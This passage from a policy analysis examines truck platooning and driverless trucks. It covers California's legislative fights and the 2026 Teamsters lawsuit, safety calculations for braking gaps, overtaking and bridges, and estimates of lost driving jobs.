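The next year's bill, AB 2286, was nearly identical. Chris Griswold, a vice-president of the union, argued that the public could not trust the companies to be open about their operations (Teamsters (2024)). He had some evidence. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the dragging. The episode also supports Newsom's argument, since the DMV used the power he had cited, although only after somebody had been hurt.

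Newsom vetoed AB 2286 on 27 September 2024. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that 35 jurisdictions allowed testing of heavy self-driving vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He did not say how many of the 35 allowed empty cabs, which was the point in dispute. He also said the bill's supporters had turned down several rounds of amendments from his office. The message includes no results from the talks on jobs he had ordered a year earlier.

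In December 2024 Aguiar-Curry introduced a narrower bill, AB 33, which would have banned driverless delivery of goods directly to homes and businesses. A first violation would have cost $10,000 and later ones $25,000. The DMV could not have issued permits for such deliveries until the legislature passed another law allowing them, according to LegiList. This is the clearest attempt to set the rules before the trucks are in use. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7, but the Senate set it aside in September 2025 at the request of one of its members. It was still inactive in May 2026, according to Solano County's transport authority (STA, 2026).

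AB 316 and AB 2286 would have stopped one-driver platoons, because they required an operator in each autonomous truck and a platoon's only driver sits in the lead truck. AB 33 might not have stopped them, because it covered only deliveries made directly to a home or business, and a platoon that runs only between transfer hubs makes none. It would have protected delivery drivers better than the long-distance drivers whom platoons replace.

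### The 2026 lawsuit

While the bills failed, the DMV was rewriting its own rules. In December 2025, Shane Gusman, the Teamsters' legislative director in California, said the union opposed "deployment and testing of this technology on our roads" (Hoodline, 2025). On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that let companies apply to test heavy trucks and eventually run them with nobody aboard. The union's two leaders in the state called the decision reckless and said the legislature should decide on a change this sweeping, according to Used Car News' *Union Group Slams Truck Regulations*.

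Teamsters California sued on 5 August 2026 in Alameda County Superior Court. Its main claim is that the DMV should have published a full economic assessment of its new rules. California's Administrative Procedure Act requires one for any major regulation, meaning one with at least $50 million in costs or benefits in its first year. The DMV put the cost of the rules at $5.8 million and skipped the assessment. The union puts the direct cost at almost $288 million and the total at almost $576 million, according to Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. The union also says that the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists.

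The union's figure of $288 million is nearly six times the threshold, so the union could still win on this point even if the figure is far too high. But the figure consists of money that developers would spend in California on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. The main claim therefore depends on the industry growing quickly there rather than on drivers losing their jobs.

According to the complaint, driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed drivers, while the DMV expected its rules to eliminate none. The DMV may be right about the first year, since companies must test at length with a driver aboard before they can run trucks without one. Its position is harder to defend over a longer period, because the industry's own association speaks of moving freight with fewer people.

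The Teamsters say the DMV denied the public "meaningful input". People had many chances to object, since the DMV published a first draft in August 2024, held a workshop and a public hearing, and took comments on two later revisions. A stronger complaint is that people had to comment without the economic assessment. Mark Dalton, in the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), accuses the union of abandoning its history of adapting to new technology. But earlier changes, such as the switch from horses to motor trucks, still left a driver on every vehicle.

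The union wants the court to set the new rules aside, forbid the DMV to enforce them and declare them a major regulation. If it wins, the old ban on heavy self-driving trucks should return. The DMV could then carry out the assessment and adopt the same rules again, so a victory would delay the rules without creating a law that requires a human operator. The public could also lose some protection, because the same package gave the DMV new powers over robotaxis, such as the power to shrink a company's fleet.

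The lawsuit did not stop testing. Aurora and Kodiak had the first permits within days (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). No ruling had been reported by early December, and politics may settle the matter sooner. The Teamsters cite a poll in which four in five Californian voters supported requiring a human operator. They also cite a promise by Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, to reverse the truck rules if elected. Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027.

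### What each remedy would do to a platoon

The International Transport Workers' Federation was more cooperative than the Teamsters, who oppose even testing. In 2017 it agreed on recommendations with truck makers and carriers in a project led by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. The recommendations included an advisory board on labour issues and a temporary permit system to control how fast driverless trucks spread, but also more pilot projects (International Transport Workers' Federation).

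| Remedy | One-driver platoon | Driver-in-every-truck platoon |
|---|---|---|
| A trained person in every truck (Teamsters) | Ends the wage saving unless the operator earns less than a driver | No change |
| Early notice and consultation (ETF) | May delay the start, but the carrier can still empty the cabs | Drivers can raise training and gap length before the carrier buys |
| Bargaining over technology (ETF) | Can set the lead driver's pay and the number of followers | Can set pay for waiting and a share of the fuel saving |
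| Temporary permits (International Transport Workers' Federation) | Slow the loss of jobs | Not needed, since no driver loses a job |
| Retraining funds (ETF) | Help drivers after they lose the job | Could pay for training in the system |
| Levy on automated distance, one form of the ETF's robot tax | Takes part of the wage saving | Could exceed the whole fuel saving |

Requiring a human in every truck is the only one of these remedies that would keep every driving job. It would do this by removing the main reason to run a one-driver platoon. By KargoBot's figures, a carrier running a two-truck platoon would lose a saving of 10% of total freight cost and still have to pay for the equipment.

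Bargaining could lead to a compromise on how many driverless trucks may follow each leader. Six trucks need one driver if five can follow a single leader, and two drivers if only two can. By the same figures, the lower limit would reduce the carrier's saving from 16.7% of freight cost to 13.3%, and twice as many drivers would keep their jobs.

A levy would need a careful definition. Suppose an American driver earns 60 cents a mile and the state charges 10 cents for each mile a truck drives with an empty cab. A follower that covers 100,000 miles a year then saves $60,000 in wages and pays $10,000, so the platoon remains worthwhile and the state has money for displaced drivers. A levy on all automated distance would also charge trucks that still have drivers. The British truck that saved £645 a year by platooning for 81% of its distance did so over about 95,000 kilometres, so a charge of one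 penny per kilometre would cost its owner about £950, more than the saving.

Retraining funds and early notice cost carriers less, so unions can win them more easily. The ETF asks for both, and for consultation when governments draft new laws. In June 2026 it complained that a declaration on cross-border tests of autonomous vehicles, signed by 18 EU countries and the Commission, ignored the workers affected.

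### Whom the unions speak for

Most American truck drivers belong to no union, and the Teamsters have no mandate to speak for them. Teamsters California represents more than 250,000 people, but they work in several industries. The 200,000 drivers in its complaint are employees, so the figure excludes owner-operators, some of whom might like to buy a driverless following truck. The poll the Teamsters cite surveyed voters, not drivers.

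Drivers outside the union could still benefit from a human-operator law, because it would cover every driver in the state and not only those under a union contract. Union carriers would also have trouble keeping a promise to leave a driver in each truck if non-union competitors could run one-driver platoons for 10% less. The Teamsters therefore have a practical reason to seek a law instead of relying on contracts, whether or not other drivers have asked them to.

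One-driver platoons already carry freight in China. The government allows no independent unions, so KargoBot's lead drivers cannot form one to negotiate how many trucks may follow them.

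## Road authorities and the safety of platoons

A road authority has to consider everyone who uses the road, including drivers who gain nothing from a platoon. It has good reason to welcome trucks that brake almost as soon as the truck ahead does. But other drivers have to overtake and merge around a long platoon, and several of its heavy trucks may be on a bridge at once. *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of two linked trucks between Venlo and the port of Rotterdam. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, commissioned it to find out how platoons affect motorway traffic and the safety and service life of bridges.

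### The gap needed to avoid a collision

Suppose two trucks are travelling at speed v when the leader brakes as hard as it can. It stops after v²/(2 × leader deceleration). The follower keeps its speed during a short delay, then brakes over its own stopping distance. To avoid a collision, the gap must cover the difference:

gap = v × delay + (v²/2) × (1/follower deceleration − 1/leader deceleration)

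The formula applies when the follower's brakes are no stronger than the leader's. At 80 km/h, v is 22.2 metres per second. If the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the follower at 5, the follower travels 8.2 metres further while braking. A delay of 0.1 seconds before the follower brakes adds 2.2 metres, for a total of about 10 metres. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 33 metres before braking, so the total is about 42 metres. The table gives the gap for other illustrative braking rates.

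| Trucks and road | Leader brakes at | Follower brakes at | Gap with 0.1 s delay | Gap with 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal brakes | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2 m | 33 m |
| Follower slightly weaker | 6 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 42 m |
| Follower heavily loaded or with worn brakes | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 23 m | 54 m |
| Wet road, follower slightly weaker | 4 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | 15 m | 46 m |

The shorter delay saves 31 metres in every row. Faster electronics could save only another 2 metres, and the rest depends on the brakes. On a wet road both trucks take longer to stop, so the same proportional difference between their brakes adds more distance.

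If the lead truck brakes at 6 m/s², a truck 7 metres behind it would have to brake at 5.4 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. Seven metres is the shortest gap that ENSEMBLE foresaw for a platoon with one driver. At KargoBot's gap of 20 metres, 4.2 m/s² would be enough. ENSEMBLE's final design for platoons with a driver in every truck has a gap of 33 metres. A driver with slightly weaker brakes than the truck ahead would need 42 metres, so the design depends on the automation starting to brake before the driver does.

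If the truck with the weaker brakes leads, braking at 5 m/s² while the follower brakes at 6 m/s², the gap between them shrinks by only about 15 centimetres. But loads change at each delivery, which affects how hard each truck can brake, and trucks that meet on the road can't easily change places. A leader with stronger brakes could instead brake only as hard as the follower can. Its stopping distance would then grow from 41 to 49 metres, so the trucks would need the extra 8 metres in front of them rather than between them.

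Trucks of different makes are harder to match. Ladino and colleagues point out that they differ in load and braking ability, and that manufacturers usually keep their platooning software confidential. An engineer at one company may therefore not know how another company's truck will respond.

### Overtaking on a two-lane road

A car can pass a platoon without facing oncoming traffic if the road has two lanes in each direction, but on an ordinary two-lane road it has to stay in the oncoming lane until it has passed the whole line of trucks. *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning with Existing Infrastructure*, a University of Wyoming study (Song, Freyre and Soe, 2026), calculates how much clear road this takes.

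The model divides overtaking into pulling out, passing and returning to the lane. The overtaking driver must be able to see far enough ahead to cover the distance the car travels, the distance an oncoming vehicle travels in the same time, and a safety margin of 160 metres. In the main example, trucks 21 metres long drive 20 metres apart at 45 mph (72 km/h), the car passes at 55 mph, and oncoming traffic travels at 50 mph.

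Overtaking one truck takes 36 seconds and 1,863 metres of clear road, while overtaking a platoon of eight takes 94 seconds and 4,561 metres. Each additional truck makes the platoon 41 metres longer, which adds about 8 seconds for a car that gains about 5 metres on the trucks every second. In that time the car covers 205 metres and an oncoming vehicle covers 180, so the driver needs another 385 metres of clear road.

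These distances are longer than many drivers would need. The car in the example starts 66 metres behind the last truck, returns to its lane 66 metres ahead of the first and passes only 10 mph faster than the trucks. At 65 mph, it would need less than 5 seconds for each extra truck. Song and colleagues didn't test the model on drivers overtaking real platoons, but overtaking takes longer with each added truck at any passing speed. Leaving generous gaps also keeps a driver in the oncoming lane for longer, which can raise the risk of a collision in the model.

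Drivers already find long trucks difficult to pass. In field observations cited by Song and colleagues, drivers overtaking a 30-metre truck with two trailers accepted an average gap of 39 seconds in the oncoming traffic, compared with 17 seconds for overtaking a car. A platoon of two trucks is about twice as long as that truck.

### How many trucks to allow

Song and colleagues then designed an algorithm that would let a road authority set limits, for each stretch of road, on a platoon's speed, the gap between its trucks and the number of trucks in it. For a sample of approaching vehicles, the algorithm compares the clear road each would need to overtake the platoon with the clear road available, given the curves, hilltops and oncoming traffic. It counts a vehicle as safe if there is enough room or if the driver chooses not to overtake.

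The algorithm uses a cautious estimate of the safe share, the lower end of its confidence interval. If that estimate is below the authority's target, the algorithm separately tries a slightly lower speed, a slightly shorter gap and one truck fewer. It keeps whichever change helps most and repeats this until it reaches the target. If it can't, it recommends a ban on overtaking. An authority can also weight the three choices, for example to preserve longer platoons by accepting lower speeds.

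In tests with samples of 10,000 simulated vehicles, the number of trucks mattered most. On a straight, flat road with 10 oncoming vehicles an hour, the algorithm allowed four trucks for a target safe share of 75%. With 50 oncoming vehicles an hour, it allowed two, the smallest possible platoon. In heavier traffic, even two trucks missed the target. With 30 oncoming vehicles an hour, the highest safe share the algorithm could reach was about 93%.

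A driver who can't see far enough may wait, so a target of 75% doesn't mean that the other 25% would crash. But it is a low standard if impatient drivers overtake anyway. The algorithm is very strict in other respects. With 30 oncoming vehicles an hour, it met the target only on curves with a radius of at least 200 kilometres, which a driver could hardly tell from a straight road. The tests didn't include single trucks, so they don't show how much of the danger comes from platooning. An authority that applied the same standard to ordinary trucks might have to ban overtaking on many roads where drivers now do it every day.

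### Two trucks or eight on US 287

Song and colleagues simulated traffic on a 25-mile stretch of US 287 between Laramie and the Colorado border to test a limit on platoon size. About half the route has several lanes in each direction, and the rest has two lanes in total. They compared allowing platoons of up to eight trucks with limiting platoons to two trucks on nearly all of the two-lane part. They simulated ten combinations of traffic volume (50 to 400 vehicles an hour) and truck share (20% or 50%), running each ten times.

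On the two-lane part, the limit raised the average speed by 0.65 mph and cut the average delay by about 17 seconds, from 272 to 255. The executive summary states that the limit reduced delays by up to 150 seconds, but that figure is the difference between the two kinds of road. Delays were 148 to 160 seconds longer on the two-lane part than on the multilane part.

The study's discussion of safety contradicts its table of results. The researchers counted conflicts, moments when two simulated vehicles would have collided unless one braked or swerved. In the discussion, they say the two-truck limit caused more conflicts because many short platoons create more places where drivers try to pass or merge. But the table shows fewer conflicts with the limit in nine of the ten combinations. With 300 vehicles an hour, half of them trucks, it lists 8,687 conflicts with the limit and 11,233 without it.

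The table also has identical rows for the two-truck limit at 150 and 300 vehicles an hour. The row for 300 is probably the mistake, since it lists 342 conflicts, compared with 5,824 without the limit. Across the remaining comparisons, the limit reduced conflicts by 11%. But the labels of the two groups could also be swapped, in which case the paper's discussion would be right. Until the researchers correct the study, an authority shouldn't use it to decide whether shorter platoons cause fewer conflicts.

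In the overtaking model, a driver who passes one platoon of eight trucks spends 94 seconds in the oncoming lane. Passing the same trucks as four separate pairs takes about 44 seconds per pair, or 177 seconds in total. With pairs, the driver spends longer in the oncoming lane overall but can wait for a safe gap before each pass. This should favour short platoons where oncoming traffic leaves frequent short gaps and few long ones.

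The simulation has other limits. Without platoons, simulated traffic averaged 63.6 mph, compared with 72 mph on the real road, and the simulation assumed dry, sunny weather. No platoons were operating in Wyoming, so the researchers could not compare the results with real platoon behaviour.

### Making room for an overtaking car

A platoon could also open a gap for a car that is partway through overtaking it. Song and colleagues designed a system in which the trucks track the overtaking car and the oncoming vehicle and predict when the two will meet. The system works out which gap the car will have reached by then. The truck behind that gap slows down to widen it, and so do the trucks behind it.

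If the system waits to widen the gap, it can predict the meeting point more accurately, but the truck then has to slow down more sharply, which disturbs the trucks behind it. In a simulation with five trucks, the oncoming vehicle started 2,000 metres away and would meet the car after 47 seconds. The system chose the gap between the second and third trucks, began to widen it after 16 seconds and took 31 seconds to add 65 metres.

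The simulation allowed the car to return to its lane at the moment the oncoming vehicle reached it, so a real road would require a much larger safety margin. It also assumed that both vehicles accelerated or decelerated at a constant rate and that the driver followed the platoon's instructions. A driver who suddenly sees an oncoming car can't wait 31 seconds, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that heavy trucks may adjust too slowly to help in such an emergency.

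### Merging and cut-ins

Song and colleagues conclude that long platoons can operate safely on multilane highways. Their simulation offers little support for this, because both versions allowed platoons of up to eight trucks on the multilane section, with no comparison to shorter platoons or single trucks there. They also left out merging traffic, which is one of the main difficulties on a motorway.

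Three 17-metre trucks with 20-metre gaps form a line 91 metres long. A car that joins the motorway beside the middle truck, travelling 10 km/h faster than the platoon, needs about 16 seconds and 400 metres to draw level with the front, and may run out of merging lane first. It can instead slow down and enter behind the platoon, or squeeze into a gap. A 4.5-metre car in the middle of a 20-metre gap has less than 8 metres in front of it and behind it, or about a third of a second at 80 km/h.

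The British trial's solution was to widen the gaps between trucks before most junctions, which cancelled much of the fuel saving. Hogema and colleagues report that the Dutch trial tested another tool for road authorities, roadside equipment that detected platooning trucks and could send them restrictions for particular parts of the network.

Hogema and colleagues also counted how often other vehicles cut in. In manual driving and with ordinary adaptive cruise control, this happened about 69 times an hour ahead of the lead truck and about 12 times an hour between the trucks. Many of those ahead of the lead truck were probably returning to the lane after overtaking. The radio link made no significant difference to cut-ins between the trucks, but the shortest gap with the link was 1 second (22 metres at 80 km/h), so this may not hold for closer platoons.

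Other vehicles cut in between the trucks more often where the road was more complicated. This happened about 4 times an hour on the stretch with the fewest cut-ins, and 13 times on one with many tunnels and slip roads. At 12 an hour for each gap, a platoon with five followers would have a cut-in every minute. A quiet coal route would probably have far fewer, which is one reason its safety record wouldn't apply to a motorway near Rotterdam.

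Traffic jams are another concern for road authorities. Ladino and colleagues cite earlier research which found that platoons may slightly reduce traffic flow on a road with spare capacity, and reduce it much more on a full one. Smoother driving could offset some of this loss. In the Dutch trial, both adaptive cruise control and the radio-linked version kept steadier speeds and gaps than the drivers did.

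### Several trucks on one bridge

When trucks drive closer together, a bridge has to carry more of them at once. If each truck weighs 40 tonnes and is 17 metres long, a 100-metre span has room for two whole trucks driving 50 metres apart, three at 20 metres and four at 7 metres, which weigh 80, 120 and 160 tonnes in total. In a traffic jam, with 2 metres between trucks, five would fit. A bridge strong enough for a line of stationary trucks can therefore carry the static weight of a platoon, though moving trucks also shake it.

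Repeated loading may be the larger problem, because it slowly cracks steel. In welded steel, fatigue damage grows roughly with the cube of the stress. If 120 trucks cross in threes instead of twos, the bridge carries 40 loads instead of 60, but each is 1.5 times as heavy. The total damage is about 2.25 times as great (40 × 1.5³ = 135, compared with 60). This calculation assumes that stress is proportional to the total weight on the bridge, which is not true of every part of the structure. On a short span that holds only one truck at a time, platooning makes much less difference.

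An authority can avoid most of the extra load by making platoons spread out before a vulnerable bridge, as ENSEMBLE planned. To decide which bridges need this, it has to know how heavily loaded the trucks are and how often platoons will cross.

### When the radio fails or lies

With the slightly unequal brakes in the earlier example, a truck 20 metres behind the leader avoids a collision only if it starts braking within about half a second of the leader. If its radio link fails, it therefore has to widen the gap before the leader next brakes hard.

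In the Dutch trial, a fault in any major part of the system, including the radio, radar and brakes, switched off the automation and returned control to the driver. Such faults in the following truck accounted for about 3% of the times radio-linked driving ended. Hogema and colleagues couldn't identify the cause in 59% of cases. Half of the linked spells lasted 31 seconds or less, compared with 4.6 minutes for ordinary adaptive cruise control, though they note that some of the shortest may have been failed attempts to switch the system on. A trained driver can cope with frequent unexplained interruptions, but a truck without a driver would need software that can always take over.

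An attacker could jam the radio or send false messages. Jamming would affect every platoon in range, and encryption can't prevent it, so followers need a safe way to respond when the signal is lost. A false message that the leader is braking could make a follower brake for no reason. At 3.5 metres per second squared, the most ENSEMBLE's platooning system can apply, it would lose 25 km/h in two seconds, and a car close behind might hit it. A false message that nothing is wrong would be more dangerous if the follower trusted it over its own radar.

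Digital signatures let a follower reject messages from outside the platoon. They don't protect it from messages sent by a truck in the platoon that an attacker controls or that has a faulty sensor. The follower should therefore brake whenever its radar detects danger, regardless of the radio message. It can also brake earlier in response to a message and check it against the radar a moment later. This risks some unnecessary braking, which a longer gap would reduce by giving the follower time to confirm the message by radar before braking.

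### A stopped truck with nobody aboard

Developers argue that a platoon's lead driver can help when a follower breaks down, but this depends on how far ahead the driver is by then. If the lead truck continues at 80 km/h for 30 seconds after a follower stops, it will be almost 700 metres away. The driver can't reverse on a motorway, and walking back would take about eight minutes. If the whole platoon stops together, the driver is much closer, but several trucks may block the road.

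Meanwhile, other drivers have to notice that the truck isn't moving. A truck approaching at 80 km/h needs 83 metres to stop if its driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. On a bend or in fog, the driver may not see the stopped truck in time. An authority could require followers to keep enough power and braking after any single fault to reach a parking area or hard shoulder. It could also require a remote operator to warn the traffic control centre immediately, so that the centre can close the lane. The lead driver could then stay with the rest of the platoon until a recovery crew arrives.

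### The crash record an authority would need

Hogema and colleagues report no safety problems or near misses in 20 days of testing. This is encouraging, but a short trial can't establish a crash rate. The German and British trials together covered about 54,000 kilometres. If ordinary trucks crashed once per million kilometres, they would have about a 95% chance of driving that far without a crash.

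If crashes occur at random, the chance of driving D kilometres without one is e^(−D/X), where X is the average distance between crashes. To be 95% confident that platoons crash less often than ordinary trucks, an authority would need platoons to drive about three times the ordinary trucks' X without a crash. In this example that is 3 million kilometres, which KargoBot's driverless service would cover in 300 days at the 10,000 kilometres a day it reports.

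KargoBot has been running for longer than that and says its platoons have had no at-fault accidents. This claim leaves out accidents blamed on others, and if a following truck brakes without reason and a car runs into it, the police may well blame the car's driver. Nobody outside the company has to accept its decision about who was at fault, either. A record of no accidents at all would be substantial evidence of safety on KargoBot's own routes, though the distance may include kilometres driven by lead trucks. An authority needs to know about every crash, whoever caused it, and the distance driven with nobody in the following trucks.

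California PATH's planned road test between California and Texas shows what a better record could contain. According to Lu and colleagues, the trucks would record their own movements and the radio messages they received, while cameras and laser sensors would record the traffic around them. An independent evaluator and the federal government would both receive the data. A 2019 California law extended permission for platoon tests on state highways and requires Caltrans, the state's transportation department, to report the results of its tests to the legislature.

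For platoons in regular service, the record should also include lost radio links, hard braking, and every stop in a traffic lane, with how long the lane took to clear. It should cover crashes between other vehicles near the platoon, because an overtaking car can hit an oncoming one without touching a truck. The authority could then compare platoons with ordinary trucks on the same roads, at the same times of day and with similar loads.

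Fatal crashes would take much longer to assess because they are rarer. If ordinary trucks had a fatal crash every 100 million kilometres, platoons would have to cover 300 million kilometres without one to meet the same standard. At 10,000 kilometres a day, this would take about 80 years. A thousand trucks each driving 300 kilometres a day could do it in less than three years.

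## How many driving jobs platoons would remove

Only one-driver platoons remove driving jobs, and only on the stretch of road where the trucks run together. With N followers behind each leader, the share of all driver-hours that these platoons remove is

share of hours on suitable motorways × share of those hours run in platoons × N/(N + 1).

Suppose long-distance drivers spend 70% of their working hours on suitable motorways, half of those hours are driven in platoons instead, and each platoon has a driver in the lead truck and four driverless trucks behind it. Four in five trucks in a platoon then need no driver, so platoons remove 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 28% of the drivers' hours. Each other row in the table changes one of these figures.

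| Case | Hours on suitable motorways | Share run in platoons | Followers | Driver-hours removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70% | 50% | 4 | 28% |
| Less motorway driving | 50% | 50% | 4 | 20% |
| Few trucks find partners | 70% | 20% | 4 | 11% |
| Nearly all trucks find partners | 70% | 90% | 4 | 50% |
| One follower | 70% | 50% | 1 | 17.5% |
| Five followers | 70% | 50% | 5 | 29% |
| Single driverless trucks on the same trips | 70% | 50% | No leader | 35% |

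Doubling the share of hours run in platoons doubles the loss of driving jobs, while adding a fifth follower increases it by only about one percentage point. On the same trips, single driverless trucks would cut jobs by 7 percentage points more than platoons of five. Carriers could probably also use them on many more trips, because they don't have to be matched with other trucks.

A motorway share of 70% may be too high. In *Driverless?*, a study of American trucking, the sociologist Viscelli (2018) estimates that driving takes only about half the working time in many of the jobs most exposed to automation. In his example of a typical 500-mile load, the truck spends about nine hours on the motorway. Delivering that load and collecting the next one takes another six to eight hours, much of it waiting. This gives a motorway share of 53% to 60%.

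The need for other trucks to platoon with also limits job losses. Routes with at least two departures a day made up nearly 40% of the kilometres in DB Schenker's network. If the company ran all those trips as two-truck platoons with one driver, and its drivers spent 70% of their hours on motorways, it would need 14% fewer driver-hours.

### Work that comes back at the transfer hubs

If the followers can drive only on motorways, one driver has to bring each trailer to a transfer hub and another has to collect it at the other end. The formula leaves out this extra work.

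Five loads like the one in Viscelli's example, each with nine hours on the motorway and seven hours of other work, take five drivers a total of 80 hours. A one-driver platoon saves 36 of those hours, or 45%. If the lead driver waits an hour for the last trailer, and each trailer needs an extra hour of labour at each hub for swapping tractors and for the local driver's detour, that adds 11 hours. The net saving would then be 25 hours, or 31%.

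Under the same assumptions, the saving with only two loads is 4 hours out of 32. Hubs therefore suit long platoons and long motorway stretches, and a carrier with two trucks might find the handover barely worthwhile.

KargoBot's follower trucks avoid most of this extra work because they drive themselves from yard to yard. With ordinary trucks, a coal route that needs 400 trucks a day employs 200 drivers if each makes two return trips. Two-truck platoons would need 100 drivers, and six-truck platoons 33. National totals could greatly understate how much a loss of this size would hurt a town that depends on one route.

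### Why the American forecasts differ

Platoons would not take over the work of most of the two or three million American truck drivers whom news reports once expected automation to replace. *Automated Trucking*, a 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, gives the official figures. Nearly 1.9 million people drove heavy trucks, many of them locally. Another 900,000 drove light delivery vehicles, and more than 400,000 were "driver/sales workers", a category that includes people who deliver pizza.

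Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, give this miscounting as one of three reasons that forecasts of millions of lost jobs are too high. The others are that drivers do more than drive, and that technology and regulation will make some kinds of trucking easier to automate than others. Monaco told Fleet Owner that 300,000 to 400,000 people drive long distances, the work most at risk, but she would not estimate how many of them would lose their jobs. One weakness of this count is that it relies on a federal survey of how Americans used their trucks in 2002.

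Viscelli reached a similar number with a different method. He divided the total revenue of large carriers in each part of the industry by the revenue per driver. Large carriers of full trailers of ordinary dry freight, for example, earned $30.5 billion, or about $174,000 per driver, which implies 175,000 drivers. He added 36,000 who haul refrigerated freight, 51,000 who drive between the terminals of companies that combine small shipments, and 32,000 who do the same for parcel companies, for a total of 294,000.

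Some of these numbers are rough. Viscelli assumes that 40% of drivers at the companies that combine shipments work between terminals, and calls this conservative, although his sources gave figures from 20% to 45%. At 20%, the total would fall by about 25,000. For parcels he counts tractors, which may have more than one driver each. He also leaves out small carriers, whose drivers could lose work to larger competitors with driverless trucks. Correcting these problems would still leave the total far below two million.

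Axios' *Automation could send long-haul truckers driving into the sunset* (2022) describes a study at the University of Michigan and Carnegie Mellon University that measured hours instead of jobs, because many truckers work for themselves. The researchers used federal data on 1.5 million shipments that travelled more than 150 miles to estimate how much of each trip was on fast roads, where driverless trucks could take over between hubs. The trucks would affect 10% of long-haul hours if they worked only in the sunny southern states, over half if they worked everywhere in spring and summer, and 94% if they worked in all conditions.

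The 94% differs from Viscelli's estimate that driving takes only half the working time because the two studies count different hours. The shipment study includes the ten-hour rests that drivers take on long trips, and assigns most of them to the motorway. It leaves out loading and waiting at warehouses, which are a large part of the working time in Viscelli's example. Its percentages measure how much time drivers would no longer spend on the road, and they overstate how much paid work would disappear.

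Taylor and Waschik's *Evaluating the impact of automation in long-haul trucking using USAGE-Hwy* models the effect on the whole American economy, assuming that carriers convert the long-haul fleet between 2021 and 2050 at a fast, medium or slow pace. The US Department of Transportation's 2021 report uses the same model. In its results, employment falls by 20% to 25% at carriers that haul for others and by 4% to 5% in companies' own fleets. These percentages are smaller partly because they include local trucking, and the model assumes that long-haul drivers can move into it.

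| Source | Trucks it considers | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscelli | Single driverless trucks between hubs, and later between some terminals | 294,000 jobs | Long-distance jobs at large carriers |
| Gittleman and Monaco | Automated trucks in general | No total for job losses | – |
| University of Michigan and Carnegie Mellon | Single driverless trucks between hubs | 10% to 94% of hours | Long-haul driving and rest |
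| GAO | Trucks that drive themselves for part of the route | Under 300,000 to over 900,000 jobs | Range in earlier studies |
| US Department of Transportation | An automated long-haul fleet | 20–25% and 4–5% of jobs | Carriers for hire and companies' own fleets |

None of these results is a forecast for platoons. GAO knew of one-driver platoons, which the International Transport Forum had described in 2017, but excluded them because no developer it interviewed was building one. Peloton turned to that system the same year. Viscelli expects one-driver platoons to eliminate fewer jobs than single driverless trucks, but he doesn't estimate the difference.

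### What a platoon forecast would look like

Applying the formula to Viscelli's 294,000 drivers gives a rough estimate for platoons. Removing 28% of those drivers' hours would eliminate the equivalent of 82,000 jobs. With one follower instead of four, the figure would be 51,000. If single driverless trucks drove all the suitable motorway hours, it would be 206,000.

The last figure is lower than 294,000 because Viscelli counts the whole job as lost and treats the local work as new jobs. The remaining 30% of the hours would provide about 88,000 jobs, not far from the 100,000 or more he projects at the hubs. His 294,000 is therefore a gross loss and is not directly comparable with net estimates, which already subtract local work.

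One-driver platoons could still remove more jobs than single driverless trucks for a time, if a human leader lets them run in places too snowy or remote for trucks travelling alone, as Lu and colleagues expect. Suppose single trucks stay in the southern states and affect 10% of long-haul hours, while platoons operate nationwide. If platoons with four followers carry half the freight, they would affect 0.94 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 38% of those hours. This depends on the followers being able to steer and brake on ice, which the lead driver can't do for them.

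All these calculations assume that freight patterns won't change, which Viscelli warns against. Walmart placed its distribution centres within a day's return drive of its shops because drivers have to rest. With driverless trucks, it could build fewer centres further apart. Platoons would give it less reason to do so, because the lead driver would still have to stop.

### The forecasts against the fleets of 2026

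GAO's interviewees in 2019 wrongly expected platoons with a driver in every truck to be widely available within five years, ahead of every other kind of automation. They were more accurate about trucks that drive themselves for part of a route, which several expected in five to ten years. Aurora began its service in Texas six years later. Viscelli's fastest realistic timetable had several thousand such trucks on the road between 2025 and 2028, which now looks slightly optimistic.

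Driverless trucks have replaced very few drivers so far. Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026, about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year. KargoBot claims 10,000 kilometres a day, which would take 50 drivers if each covered 200 kilometres per shift on its short routes. If lead trucks account for half that distance, the figure would be 25.

If Aurora puts 1,000 trucks on the road and each runs more than 20 hours a day, doing the work of two drivers, they will replace 2,000 drivers, or 0.7% of Viscelli's total. KargoBot hopes to have 10,000 trucks within a few years. Of these, 5,000 would be followers if they ran in pairs, and about 8,300 if they ran in platoons of six. If the trucks work two shifts a day, that would remove 10,000 to 17,000 driving jobs in China.

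Developers describe the change as drivers moving into other work. *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), by Daimler Truck's subsidiary Torc, says that automation will "augment and improve, not replace" the workforce. Lu and colleagues expect drivers to shift to local trips, remote oversight and supervising several vehicles. Neither says how many displaced drivers these jobs could employ, and a platoon's lead driver supervises several vehicles because the others no longer have drivers.

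### The jobs that go

Long-haul driving is one of the better-paid jobs open to people without a degree. According to GAO, almost 65% of truck and delivery drivers in 2012–2016 had no education beyond high school, compared with 36% of other workers. A study cited by GAO found that heavy-truck drivers who lose their jobs might never make up the lost earnings, even after finding other work.

The jobs at risk differ in pay and working conditions. Of Viscelli's 294,000, about 83,000 are at parcel companies and carriers that combine shipments. These drivers earned roughly $60,000 to $69,000 a year, many belonged to a union, and they tended to stay in their jobs. The other 211,000 jobs are at carriers of full trailers, where drivers earned $47,000 to $54,000, spent weeks away from home and often left within a year. Weighted by the number of jobs in each group, average pay was about $53,000.

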